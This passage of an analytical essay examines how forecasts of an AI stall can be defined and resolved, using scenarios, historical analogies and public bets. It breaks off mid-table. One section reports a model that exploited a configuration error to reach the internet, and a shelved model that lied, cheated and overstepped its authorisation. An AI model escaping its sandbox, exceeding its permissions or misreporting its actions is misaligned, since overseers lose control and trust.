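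More generally, an outcome is a fizzle if AI's impact falls below *E*(*y*), the impact that people expected in year *y*. If expectations rise between 2023 and 2026, every outcome between *E*(2023) and *E*(2026) is a fizzle for a reader in 2026 but not for one in 2023. To set the boundary, Aaronson and Barak would have to name a date and a group of people. They could, for instance, use the median answer to a survey taken that April. The group matters because expectations varied so much even then. One commenter on the essay was tempted to vote for AI-Fizzle because he saw no path from language models to true AI, while another could "just about imagine" a second AI winter.

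The essay also sets a fixed standard, under which AI-Fizzle falls short of the industrial and computer revolutions and the 21st century does not become the "century of AI". This standard is the same for every reader, but nobody can be sure much before 2100 whether AI has met it. It can also conflict with the standard based on expectations. AI exactly as important as the computer would badly disappoint many people in 2026, but it would match one of the revolutions that AI-Fizzle is supposed to fall short of.

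Aaronson and Barak allow for several causes of a stall. The technology itself might stop improving, which would produce something like a flatline. Or the data and computing power needed for better and more reliable AI might grow so fast that humans remain the more reliable and energy-efficient choice for most jobs. AI worth much more than it costs could then always be a couple of decades away, like nuclear fusion, and the result would be something like weak impact. They also wonder whether AI could fizzle "by political fiat", which would be something like an imposed stop.

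A forecaster watching for AI-Fizzle would therefore need several separate lists of early signs. A bill moving through Congress is evidence for the political version, but it is almost no help in judging whether larger training runs still work. Combining the versions also creates a small inconsistency. Aaronson and Barak write that regulation is "not terribly important" in AI-Fizzle, which makes sense if the technology itself has stalled, but not if regulation caused the stall.

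Daniel Paleka made a broader version of this objection in a comment on Aaronson and Barak's post. He argued that the five worlds sort outcomes, not the worlds that lead to them, so two worlds that differ in only one decision by one person could end up in different categories. He concluded that the categories give no actionable information, because people need to know what to do before the outcome arrives.

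The objection is right about forecasting. If a single court ruling separates AI-Fizzle from a world where AI transforms the economy, we cannot learn which is coming by studying the technology. The objection is less damaging to Aaronson and Barak's stated aim of making assumptions explicit, which they hoped would help ground the debate about AI's risks. They said they were concentrating on extreme cases, that reality could be a mixture, and that humanity could move from one world to another. They noted that Russell Impagliazzo's five worlds of complexity theory, on which they modelled theirs, are different because they correspond to mutually exclusive mathematical conjectures, so we have always lived in exactly one of them. Replying to a different commenter, Aaronson suggested that the AI worlds were points on a continuum. If so, anyone who wants a boundary between AI-Fizzle and its neighbour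 has to add one.

A page on the discussion forum LessWrong defines AI-Fizzle as the futures in which transformative AI, usually understood as AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, "is never created". This definition doesn't depend on what people expected or on why the AI never arrives. But it has no deadline, so nobody can confirm a fizzle by any finite date, although building the AI would disprove it.

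The two definitions differ on how to classify a long interruption. Suppose AI research stalls in 2028 for thirty years, and a new approach then transforms the world in 2060. People living in 2045 would have good reason to call their world AI-Fizzle in Aaronson and Barak's sense, but under LessWrong's definition it never was. Those thirty years matter a great deal for most practical purposes, and a definition that leaves them out isn't much use for planning a career or a data centre.

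The second sentence of the definition on LessWrong's page adds that AI's overall effect remains smaller than that of the industrial revolution or the computer revolution. If AI turned out to matter more than computers but less than the industrial revolution, the first sentence would make it a fizzle, because transformative AI would not have arrived, but the second could be read either way. Adding a date and choosing one of the two revolutions would turn the definition into an ordinary shortfall, such as "no AI with an effect as large as the computer revolution by the end of 2040", though somebody would still have to judge how large the effect was.

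### "Slow" in 2023 and in 2026

The British government has twice described a slow future for AI in 2030. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) contains a scenario called "AI Disappoints", which the office developed in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit and published in April 2025. The office's 2026 edition replaces it with "Slow Burn". Both scenarios score 1 out of 5 for capability.

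| In 2030 | AI Disappoints | Slow Burn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longer tasks | AI struggles with multi-step tasks such as complex reasoning | In fields such as software and cybersecurity, AI completes tasks that take an experienced human days |
| Agents | Semi-autonomous, and only in organisations that overcame practical barriers | Groups of agents plan, delegate and check each other's work |
| Human oversight | Usually close | Intermittent |
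| Main weaknesses | Factual accuracy, complex reasoning, high-quality video | New insights, open-ended tasks, keeping skills learnt after release |
| Investment | A brief financial crisis in 2025, after which investors turn to fusion and quantum computing | A market correction in 2028, mostly over by 2030 |
| Effect on work | Most jobs unaffected | Losses mostly in junior and routine roles, though much office work changes |

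"Slow" clearly includes more than it used to. In Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code, outperforms experts wherever a computer can check the answer, and speeds up AI research without fully automating it. Nothing like this happens in AI Disappoints. The length of the work even overlaps with the most advanced systems in the earlier edition. One of its scenarios with a capability score of 5 had an AI that could work on the same task for several days or weeks. (The comparison is loose, because that is the machine's working time and Slow Burn refers to how long a human would take. The earlier system was also far more general and needed little or no oversight.)

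Both scenarios can be a 1 because the level of AI that counts as a 1 rises as AI improves. The Government Office for Science says that readers should interpret the 2026 scores relative to the current state of AI, and that a 1 for capability still means systems "substantially more capable than those available today". The office also changed its view of how much AI could disappoint. It says Slow Burn reflects more clearly that AI is "unlikely to conclusively disappoint", since companies could find new ways to use existing systems even without radical improvements.

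This is reasonable for planning. A civil servant who starts work in 2026 gains nothing from preparing for a version of 2030 with weaker AI than she already has. The office excluded estimates of likelihood from its 2026 edition, so it has no forecast to protect by redefining the slow case. But anyone who says in 2030 that "the government's slow scenario came true" will have to specify which slow scenario they mean. The same applies to other published slow cases, including those from the OECD, the Centre for Future Generations and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

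Slow Burn combines a slowdown with weak impact. Progress slows only after 2028, because of limits on computing power, data and current model designs, and AI adds little to economic growth. AI Disappoints adds something close to an imposed stop to both of these, since many AI researchers in the scenario think they could fix the remaining problems if they had the investment. The office asks whether slower development might reduce investment, which could slow development further. If that happens, there may be no good way to tell whether the stall began with the funding or the technology.

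AI keeps improving in both scenarios. If it stopped improving tomorrow, AI capability in 2030 would be below the bottom of the 2026 scale. The office says that its lower bounds are not absolute minima, so it hasn't ruled this out. But a department that tests its policies against all five scenarios will not have tested them against the strictest kind of stall.

### Nuclear power and airliners

Aaronson and Barak compare AI-Fizzle to nuclear power, which thrilled people at first but had fulfilled little of its potential decades later. They add that many would blame this on society and politics more than on technology, but they give no figures.

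Nuclear power is a better example of weak impact than of a flatline. Engineers went on designing better reactors, but the impact was weak at least by the standards of the 1950s, when enthusiasts hoped that nuclear power would make electricity almost free. Whether it was also an imposed stop depends on the country. France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, while neighbouring Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. Both countries had access to much the same technology, so the difference must be largely political. The United States is harder to classify, because reactors there also became very expensive to build. Safety rules account for some of the expense, and that part is both economic and political.

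Germany's decision reduced nuclear power in Germany regardless of what France did. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the frontier of AI is the best system anywhere, so a ban in one country might only change where that system is.

The cruising speed of a typical airliner has barely changed since the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958, and is still a little below the speed of sound. The speed of the fastest airliner in service rose sharply in 1976, when Concorde began carrying passengers at twice the speed of sound, and fell again in 2003, when Concorde retired without a successor. A forecaster who had predicted in 1960 that airliners would never break the sound barrier would have been wrong, even though no airline flies faster than sound today. A resolution criterion for AI should therefore specify whether reaching the threshold once is enough, because a developer could withdraw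 a model that was too expensive to run, just as the airlines withdrew Concorde.

Flying also had more effect on society after speeds stopped rising, because it became much cheaper and far more people could afford it. Airlines preferred to pay for lower fuel use and longer range, though engineers could still build faster aircraft. Something similar could happen to AI. In Slow Burn, developers turn to making products out of existing models and compete increasingly on price. A chart of time horizons would then look like a stall even though a dollar kept buying more. Both trends would matter, and a forecaster who had said only that "AI" would stall could cite whichever was convenient.

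### The pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are a more recent test case for what counts as an imposed stop. The company paused some of its training in August and again in September, then shelved a model it had planned to release.

The September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, cut off their internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it fixed. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

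The shelved model was GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had cancelled the model's planned October launch over safety concerns. People had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or telling users what it had done. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, nearly two months later.

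These were real decisions to hold back AI, and the work they interrupted was apparently still producing gains. They don't count as an imposed stop because they didn't last. If the frontier time horizon doubles every seven months, stopping all progress for 11 days leaves it about 4% lower than it would have been, and stopping for two months leaves it about 18% lower. Either difference would be very hard to see in METR's data, and these estimates are too high if other developers kept going or if OpenAI's researchers spent the pause on something useful. There is also no sign that the money has run out. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI is raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, although it has put off its stock market listing until next year.

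A sceptic who took the late-September news as the start of a stall would have been premature. But the November release doesn't show that progress kept its earlier pace. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the launch, lists gains over GPT-6 Astra of 5.2% on a benchmark of AI agents, 6.2% on a test of professional work and 9% on a scientific one. The new model also cost less than a third as much to run on the agent benchmark. Three gains on different tests, about eleven weeks after the previous model, aren't enough to show whether the trend has changed. If AI turns out to be getting cheaper faster than it is getting more capable, it may be starting to resemble the airliners.

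The shelved model also shows why a criterion needs to distinguish between the best AI that exists and the best AI that people can use. GPT-6.1 Astra existed in September, so cancelling its release didn't lower the frontier. But the criterion suggested earlier for month-long projects counts only publicly available models. If a developer in 2030 had a model that could complete such projects but kept it in-house because it goes beyond its instructions, the forecast would fail by that criterion even though the capability had arrived on time.

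## Drawing the line at a named capability

People who expect a stall often describe it by what AI will never be able to do, such as write a great novel, run a company or do the housework. They are claiming both that AI won't have the capability by some date and that improvement will have stopped before reaching it. The tests for a flatline or a shortfall cover the second claim. Testing the first requires naming the capability precisely enough that an optimist and a sceptic who look at the same events will agree on whether AI has it.

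### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts check the wording of a forecast by imagining a clairvoyant who can see every future event. The wording passes this clairvoyance test if the clairvoyant could tell whether the forecast came true without asking what any part of it meant.

The claim that AI progress will stop before robots can do the housework is too vague to judge. Even the clairvoyant, looking into every kitchen in 2030, couldn't settle it if one robot vacuumed, another folded towels in a laboratory and a third cooked badly. Naming one chore, such as emptying the dishwasher, makes the claim easier to judge. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, quotes a bet that defines this chore carefully. The robot has to wash dishes reliably, take them out of an ordinary dishwasher and stack them in a cabinet, without breaking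 any and in less than 120% of the average human time.

That settles the questions of speed and breakages, but the clairvoyant would still have others. The answers below are arbitrary, and a forecaster could choose different ones.

| Detail | The clairvoyant's question | A possible answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Whose dishwasher? | A full one in each of ten homes that the developer has never seen |
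| Success rate | How often is "reliably"? | At least 45 of 50 attempts |
| Cost | Does a $5 million prototype count? | No, anyone must be able to rent the robot for under $1,000 a month |
| Help | May a person steer it from another room? | No, but the resident may show it once where things go |
| Date | By when? | The end of 2030 |
| Judge | Who decides, and what if nobody holds a test? | A consumer group that both sides name now. If no developer enters a robot, the capability counts as absent |

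The number of attempts matters as much as the required success rate. If the rule were nine successes out of ten, a robot that really succeeds 80% of the time would pass by luck 38% of the time. If the rule were 45 out of 50, which is the same rate, that robot would pass only 5% of the time, while one that really succeeds 95% of the time would still pass 96% of the time.

Human help is harder to specify, since people help AI systems in many ways and often don't record it. *Hurtling through 2026*, a set of forecasts on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted what AI would be able to do during the year. Its author then asked two AI models which predictions had already come true. The models judged that AI had probably passed a test that involved making a game from a one-paragraph prompt, citing games that their sellers advertised as almost entirely AI-made. The author suspected that most of those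 games had taken much more human work than one paragraph. The author also set a second, harder test for several capabilities. For games, it was a text adventure with at least ten hours of play that the author considered as good as a named classic. Having two tests per capability makes it easier to see how far AI has got, and the phrase "that I consider" at least shows who the judge is.

The rule for what happens if nobody holds a test also favours one side. In the dishwasher example it favours the sceptic, because a developer might have a suitable robot but not want to enter it. Without such a rule, the two sides could disagree in 2031 about whether the robot would have passed.

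A wording can pass the clairvoyance test and still be a poor boundary. The final version is clear about dishwashers, but the original claim was about housework, and a robot that meets the new criterion might be unable to make a bed.

### Yudkowsky's challenge

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for arguing that advanced AI could destroy humanity, describes a conference panel of famous AI researchers. Most agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can, was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them from the audience to name the least impressive accomplishment they were very confident nobody could achieve in the next two years. After a silence, two panellists answered, more tentatively than before.

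One answer was a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other was about Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that a reader needs common sense to interpret. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" is the suitcase. AI systems had recently scored between 50% and 60%, and the panellist was confident that they would not reach 80% or 90% within two years, whatever technique people used.

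A few months later, a new result on Winograd schemas reached about 70%. Yudkowsky wrote when the prediction had a year left, and he imagined the panellist was getting nervous. The prediction held, but only narrowly, because language models reached about 90% on the best-known set of these problems in mid-2019. The dishwasher answer is harder to judge because it didn't specify a success rate, a speed or a kitchen. No robot was doing the job in ordinary homes by then, but a slow laboratory robot that had practised on one machine could arguably have met the wording.

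The word "least" makes the challenge hard. Anyone could have safely replied that AI would not be running a country in two years, but that answer would not have distinguished one forecaster's view from another's. The least impressive thing that a forecaster considers impossible has to lie just beyond what they expect AI to do, so it is the boundary most likely to prove them wrong soon.

Yudkowsky concluded that the panellists had no real model of future progress. He reasoned that if they could tell what would be impossible for decades, they should have had weaker predictions about the next two years ready. The silence is consistent with less damaging explanations. He notes that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was in the room, and that DeepMind might have gone and done whatever they named. A forecaster can also be confident about a whole project without knowing the order in which its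 parts will be finished. A builder can be sure that a cathedral will take more than two years without knowing whether the north tower will be up by then. The silence is therefore only weak evidence against the panellists' long timelines, though it does mean that most of them had offered no prediction that events in the next two years could contradict.

The reverse challenge, for someone who expects rapid progress, is to name the most impressive thing they are very confident AI *will* do within two years. Yudkowsky argued that people can rarely make confident predictions about the timing of big developments more than a year or two ahead. This is as much a problem for a forecaster who is sure AGI will arrive by a given year as for one who is sure it is decades away.

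He also cites an example of how much wording matters. In work published in 2017, Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers. Those asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers gave a 50% chance of this happening within 121 years. A randomly chosen group, asked the same about every *task*, gave a 50% chance within 44 years, though a clairvoyant would have given nearly the same answer to both questions. A commenter on the essay suggested that the estimates differed because the first group had just estimated dates for automating several specific occupations, each harder than the last, and wanted to stay consistent.

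### Kapor and Kurzweil: the Turing test by 2029

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges hold typed conversations with people and with a machine and try to tell which is which. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), $20,000 is at stake.

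*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules of the bet. Three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece. The judges label each candidate human or machine and rank all four by how human they seem. To pass, the computer must fool at least two of the three judges, and its median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. A committee with one member from each side and a neutral third chooses the judges and works out the details. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029.

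The bet is still open because of its two-hour interview. AI systems have already passed shorter tests. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants talk for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time and then pick the human. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a human character. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes a follow-up with fifteen-minute conversations, in which judges picked the newer GPT-5 59% of the time. Because these are different models, the drop from 73% to 59% can't be attributed to the longer conversations. Llama 3.1, which was in both experiments, scored 56% in each. Tripling the length made no visible difference to that model's score, but two hours is eight times as long as fifteen minutes, and a committee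 could pick more experienced judges.

Language doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle either. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Finnish version of the test in which the judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. But with so few games, judges who could spot the machine 65% of the time might have produced the same result.

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that a perfect imitation of a person should score 50%, and that a higher score means the judges were looking for the wrong signs. It regards such results as success at a very simple version of the test, one at which people do badly. Instructions also affect the score. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that GPT-4.5's score fell to 36% without instructions to play a character. Kurzweil's general rules set no limit on such instructions,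 so the version that counts for the bet is presumably the one with good instructions.

Kurzweil's rules also leave a clairvoyant with several questions. A session has at least three trials, but he doesn't specify whether the computer must pass all, most or just one. This matters because luck plays a large part. If a computer were impossible to tell from a person, and each judge labelled one candidate a machine at random, the computer would fool at least two judges 84% of the time. But it would have no advantage over the three people in the ranking, so it would match or beat two of them about half the time, or somewhat more because ties count in its favour. If it had a one-half chance of passing each trial, it would pass all three 12.5% of the time and at least one 87.5%. Kurzweil can also call extra sessions before 2029 if he raises the money, which gives a borderline machine more chances.

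The rules define a "Human" as someone whose intelligence no machine intelligence has enhanced, even through an external computer. Taken literally, that could exclude many office workers by 2029. The two men can change any rules that prove unfair, unworkable or inconsistent with Turing's intent. This is sensible for a 27-year bet, but it means that part of the boundary can still move. Commenters on *AGI When?*, another Manifold question, point out that developers train their models to be honest, so a system clever enough to pass might fail because nobody had trained it to pretend to be a person.

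Forecasters disagree a good deal about the outcome. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, answering Barnett's (2020) question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, gave Kurzweil an 85% chance as of October 2025. A month later, *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* showed Manifold traders at 52% and 55% on two versions of the same question. Some of that gap may reflect the rules rather than expectations about AI.

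Kurzweil has already rejected one claim of early success. In 2014, organisers of a Turing test announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. *How hard should the Turing test be?* reports that Kurzweil talked to the chatbot, found it lacking and published the transcript. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

### Alexander and Vitor: five pictures

The blogger Scott Alexander was less patient with his own bet. In June 2022, image generators such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw the objects in a prompt but often mixed up how they related. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, they might put the lipstick on the astronaut. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), Alexander recalls predicting that such problems would go away with "a few months of future research". A commenter called Vitor replied that the problems showed that the generators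 lacked an internal model of the world, and that solving them seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general intelligence.

They bet $100 on five prompts. On 1 June 2025, they would give each prompt to the best image model available and generate ten pictures. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was correct "in every particular". If they disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide. Robots could stand in for people in the pictures, because some models refused to draw people.

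In September 2022, Alexander announced that he had won his bet almost three years early, based on pictures from Google's Imagen. He counted three prompts as correct. His readers disagreed, and Edwin Chen, whose company Surge employs people to evaluate AI outputs, had his staff judge the pictures. They accepted only one. In the others, the bell on a llama's tail looked more like a globe, and a robot farmer stood in a place that didn't look much like a cathedral, holding a basketball that was more orange than red. Alexander accepted the verdict and agreed to wait.

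In January 2024 Chen's team tried again with newer models and accepted the results for two prompts, one fewer than the three Alexander needed. Traders on prediction markets had put the chance of a win by the end of 2023 at 62%, and some were furious. Late in 2024, Alexander thought another version of Imagen had reached three, but he couldn't get hold of Chen to confirm it. On the agreed day in June 2025, ChatGPT got all five right at the first attempt, and Gwern ruled that Alexander had won.

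Both early disputes were about the phrase "in every particular", which set a strict standard. Alexander's first claim clearly missed it, but people still had to decide when a round object on a tail counts as a bell and when orange counts as red. Gwern was willing to call the final basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. This didn't affect the result, since the other four pictures were enough. A named judge and a fixed date kept the argument from going on indefinitely.

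Allowing ten attempts per prompt made the bet easier to win than it looks. A model that gets any one picture right only 10% of the time has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of producing at least one correct picture in ten, and a 77% chance of doing so for three or more of the five prompts. The winning model didn't need this leniency, but Alexander could have won with one that was wrong nine times out of ten, which is far from what Vitor meant by "truly solving" the problem.

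Both men's original claims held up worse than the result of their bet suggests. Alexander won, but what he had said would take "a few months" took more than two years. Vitor lost on terms he had accepted, and a model without general intelligence now does what he had called AI-complete. He could still point out, as Alexander does, that the winning model failed on a harder prompt with a fox, a raven, a key, a basketball and a newspaper headline.

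### Marcus and Brundage: ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on a much broader bet in December 2024. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a well-known critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow its plot and know when to laugh
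2. Read a new novel and answer questions about its characters and their motives
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who isn't an expert
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help
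8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same terms
10. Convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

The threshold of eight tasks matters most. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, and three of them require work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel prize. Even if AI does everything else on the list, it must do at least one of those three for him to win. So he is betting partly that AI will match the best people in the world, not just competent adults and experts.

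The two sides also have the most room to argue over "calibre", because a book can deserve a Pulitzer without winning one, and real juries disagree. Marcus and Brundage leave such questions to a jointly chosen panel of judges, who have broad discretion and can take months. The judges can also decide how general the winning systems are. Ten completely separate systems would not qualify, though some tailoring to each task is allowed.

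Their rule on cost fails the clairvoyance test. AI counts as able to do a task if somebody could have got it to do the task with modest resources, for instance $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody tried. The aim is fair, since AI shouldn't fail a task merely because no company expected to profit from it. But a clairvoyant sees only what happens, so the judges may have to rule on experiments that never took place.

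Marcus and Brundage later softened and clarified the task on proofs, after Daniel Litt raised concerns and discussed them with Ernest Davis, who had originally framed the challenge. The proofs may now rely only on results that are already in computer-checked libraries of mathematics, or that the AI can trace back to such libraries with a limited amount of extra reading. Marcus and Brundage left the page limit for that reading to be set later. The standard is still strict, because the AI has to convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics without failing on any. A system that handles 95% of such papers would get all 20 right 36% of the time, and one that handles 90% would do so only 12% of the time.

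The bet has more than a year to run. Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus will give $2,000 if he does, so Brundage would need to be about 91% sure of winning for the odds to be fair. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* collectively gave him a 17% chance. Both men have promised to donate their own amount whatever happens, so the loser only gives up the choice of charity. The stakes are therefore a weaker sign of confidence than they appear, although Brundage put a number on views he had already stated in public by agreeing to these odds.

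### Reaching the capability by another route

All three bets name capabilities because the bettors think these capabilities indicate something larger, such as human-level intelligence or real understanding, but AI can reach a named capability without having that larger quality.

Chess is the standard example. *The AI Progress Paradox* recalls that in the early days of computing, people assumed a machine would have to master thinking before it could play chess well, since the only chess players they knew were human. Programmers then wrote strong chess programs that searched through enormous numbers of moves, a method that has little to do with how people think about anything else. Yudkowsky writes that when IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, we learned something about progress in AI, but also that chess was easier than it had seemed.

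Suppose that in 1970 a researcher thought a computer had a 90% chance of beating the world chess champion by 1997 if AI became much more general, and a 5% chance if it didn't. A win would then favour general progress by a likelihood ratio of 18 to 1. But if fast search alone made a win 60% likely, the true ratio was only 1.5 to 1. The researcher's only mistake would have been to underestimate what narrow AI could do.

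Yudkowsky argues that the first impressive tasks AI accomplishes will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. If a sceptic lists twenty tasks that supposedly require general intelligence, the first one AI accomplishes will probably be one that never required it. That first success therefore deserves less weight than the sceptic would have given it in advance. People who point this out afterwards are often accused of moving the goalposts, which they could avoid by writing down beforehand which methods would count.

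The method a system uses is also evidence. After DeepMind's AlphaGo beat top players at Go in 2016 and 2017, Yudkowsky read how it worked and concluded that it used much more general techniques than Deep Blue had. He took this as a sign that existing techniques would go further than expected, but didn't claim to know how near that made AGI.

A newer case concerns ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of game-like puzzles that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules by trying things. People can solve all of the puzzles. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. On 3 September the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

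Both scores came from the same model on the same date, but with different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information and carries out its actions. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which treats every developer's model alike. The higher score came from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage context, the record of earlier events that a model has to work with. Only the higher score would have proved wrong a sceptic who had set the boundary at 90%.

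Whether the second harness amounts to a side route depends on what it contributes. Deep Blue's search was useful for little besides chess, but keeping track of a long series of events is useful for almost any long task. A harness that does it well could reasonably count as part of the AI system, much as a notebook counts as part of how a person works. But OpenAI's engineers built these features and other developers' models didn't have them, so the 99.9% result can't be used to compare models. Running the same harness on long tasks unlike these puzzles would help settle the question. If Astra improved about as much on those tasks, the harness would look like a general gain.

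The standard score is hard to dismiss in any case, since it is more than a hundred times the best score of six months earlier. But it doesn't settle what the benchmark indicates. OpenAI described ARC-AGI-3 as saturated, while the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Researchers have the same disagreement about the Turing test. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes people who think language models have passed it and are therefore intelligent, others who think they have passed without being intelligent, and others who think they haven't passed. Bergen, one of the researchers behind the five-minute tests, says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

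### Asking for several capabilities

One reply is to name several varied capabilities instead of one, because a narrow trick that works for chess doesn't help with writing obituaries. Suppose each of ten tasks has a 30% chance of being solved by some narrow trick by the deadline. If the tricks are unrelated, the chance that at least eight tasks are solved this way is about 0.16%, so AI success on eight of the ten would be strong evidence of general ability.

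The calculation depends on the tricks being unrelated. If one trick works for all ten tasks, the chance goes back up to 30%, and ten tasks are no better than one. *The AI Progress Paradox* makes this point about the tests that AI systems were passing around the time of GPT-4, such as reading comprehension and the bar exam. Someone could do any of them in their first five minutes in a job, and none required long drafting and revising. The essay compares this to a tennis player winning all four major tournaments, which is impressive but doesn't make us expect the player to win the Tour de France.

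So the tasks should differ in ways that matter. Marcus and Brundage's list does this fairly well, since it includes long projects such as books and large programs as well as quick tasks such as following a film. It leaves out physical work, partly because they didn't want the bet to depend on advances in hardware.

How many of the listed tasks AI must do matters as much as how varied the list is. The bet with the dishwasher robot also covered several benchmarks and Tesla's self-driving software, but the side that expected slower progress lost if more than one item came true by the end of 2025. Two benchmark results could therefore decide the bet even if the robot item never came true. One bettor on that side wrote that they would very probably lose unless something odd happened, such as researchers no longer publishing results on the benchmarks. He also said his timelines had been too long.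 The varied list gave him little protection because the rule didn't require AI to succeed at different kinds of tasks.

A longer list gives people more to argue about, because every task needs its own success rate, limits on help, and judge. Requiring success on most of the tasks also pushes the boundary further away, so a forecaster may have to wait years for a result.

Some people avoid lists by betting on the economy. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a wager, agreed in August 2026, on whether real GDP per person in the United States will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The side that expects this, which includes the philosopher William MacAskill, has put up $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even on average if the chance is 20%. The bettors measure growth from the previous peak, since otherwise a full recovery from a 15% collapse would count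 as growth of nearly 18%.

AI seems unlikely to cause growth above 15% by being good at one narrow thing. But growth is a much less direct measure of what AI systems can do. Regulation, slow adoption or a shortage of electricity could keep growth below 15% even if AI passed every task on Marcus and Brundage's list, and the side betting against fast growth would still win.

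## Published stall scenarios checked against what happened

Some published stall scenarios are now old enough to compare with events. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, put numbers in its scenario, while the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, and Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on LessWrong, described theirs in words. The OECD's number failed first, though less clearly than it initially seems.

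### The OECD's "Progress Stalls"

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote four scenarios for the OECD, one each for AI progress stalling, slowing, continuing and accelerating. They gave no probabilities but concluded that the evidence could not rule out any of the four. The paper was published in February 2026 and used information available up to October 2025. The OECD says the paper contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026.

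In Progress Stalls, the best AI systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025. Companies keep finding uses for them, but people still have to write detailed prompts, supply the context and check the results. The authors suggest that larger models and more reasoning training, which rewards a model for working step by step towards correct answers, could stop producing gains. Developers could also run short of data or computing power, investors could pull back, and public caution or government policy could slow progress. Because the scenario covers both technical limits and imposed stops, it doesn't identify which one is responsible if AI levels off.

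The paper's case for a stall rests partly on GPT-4.5, which reportedly gained less from its size than OpenAI had hoped. It also rests on the computing power used for reasoning training, which had been growing about tenfold a year while total training compute grew only about fourfold. Growth in reasoning training would therefore probably have to slow to the fourfold rate from 2026. Against a stall, the paper notes that better algorithms had halved the computing needed for a given performance roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. It also describes at least some incremental improvement as likely even if scaling disappointed, which fits poorly with a scenario that has almost none.

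The Progress Stalls scenario describes the plateau partly through the OECD's nine capability indicators, which run from 1 to 5, with 5 at about human level. All nine scores stay where they were. Language, creativity, vision and knowledge score 3. Social interaction, problem solving, metacognition (monitoring one's own reasoning), physical manipulation and robotic intelligence score 2.

These scores make a poor boundary. They describe the AI of late 2024, so they were about a year old when the authors stopped collecting information. They are also coarse, and five of the nine are the same in the Progress Slows scenario. An expert panel would have to reassess AI before anyone could say whether a score had changed.

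### The arithmetic behind the number

Task length is easier to check. For software, Hobbs and colleagues start with a task length of 137 minutes at a 50% success rate and a doubling time of seven months, then apply a different rule in each scenario. The last column below follows from their rules, with time counted from the end of October 2025.

| Scenario | Rule | Software tasks in mid-2030 | Reaches 16 hours |
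| --- | --- | --- | --- |
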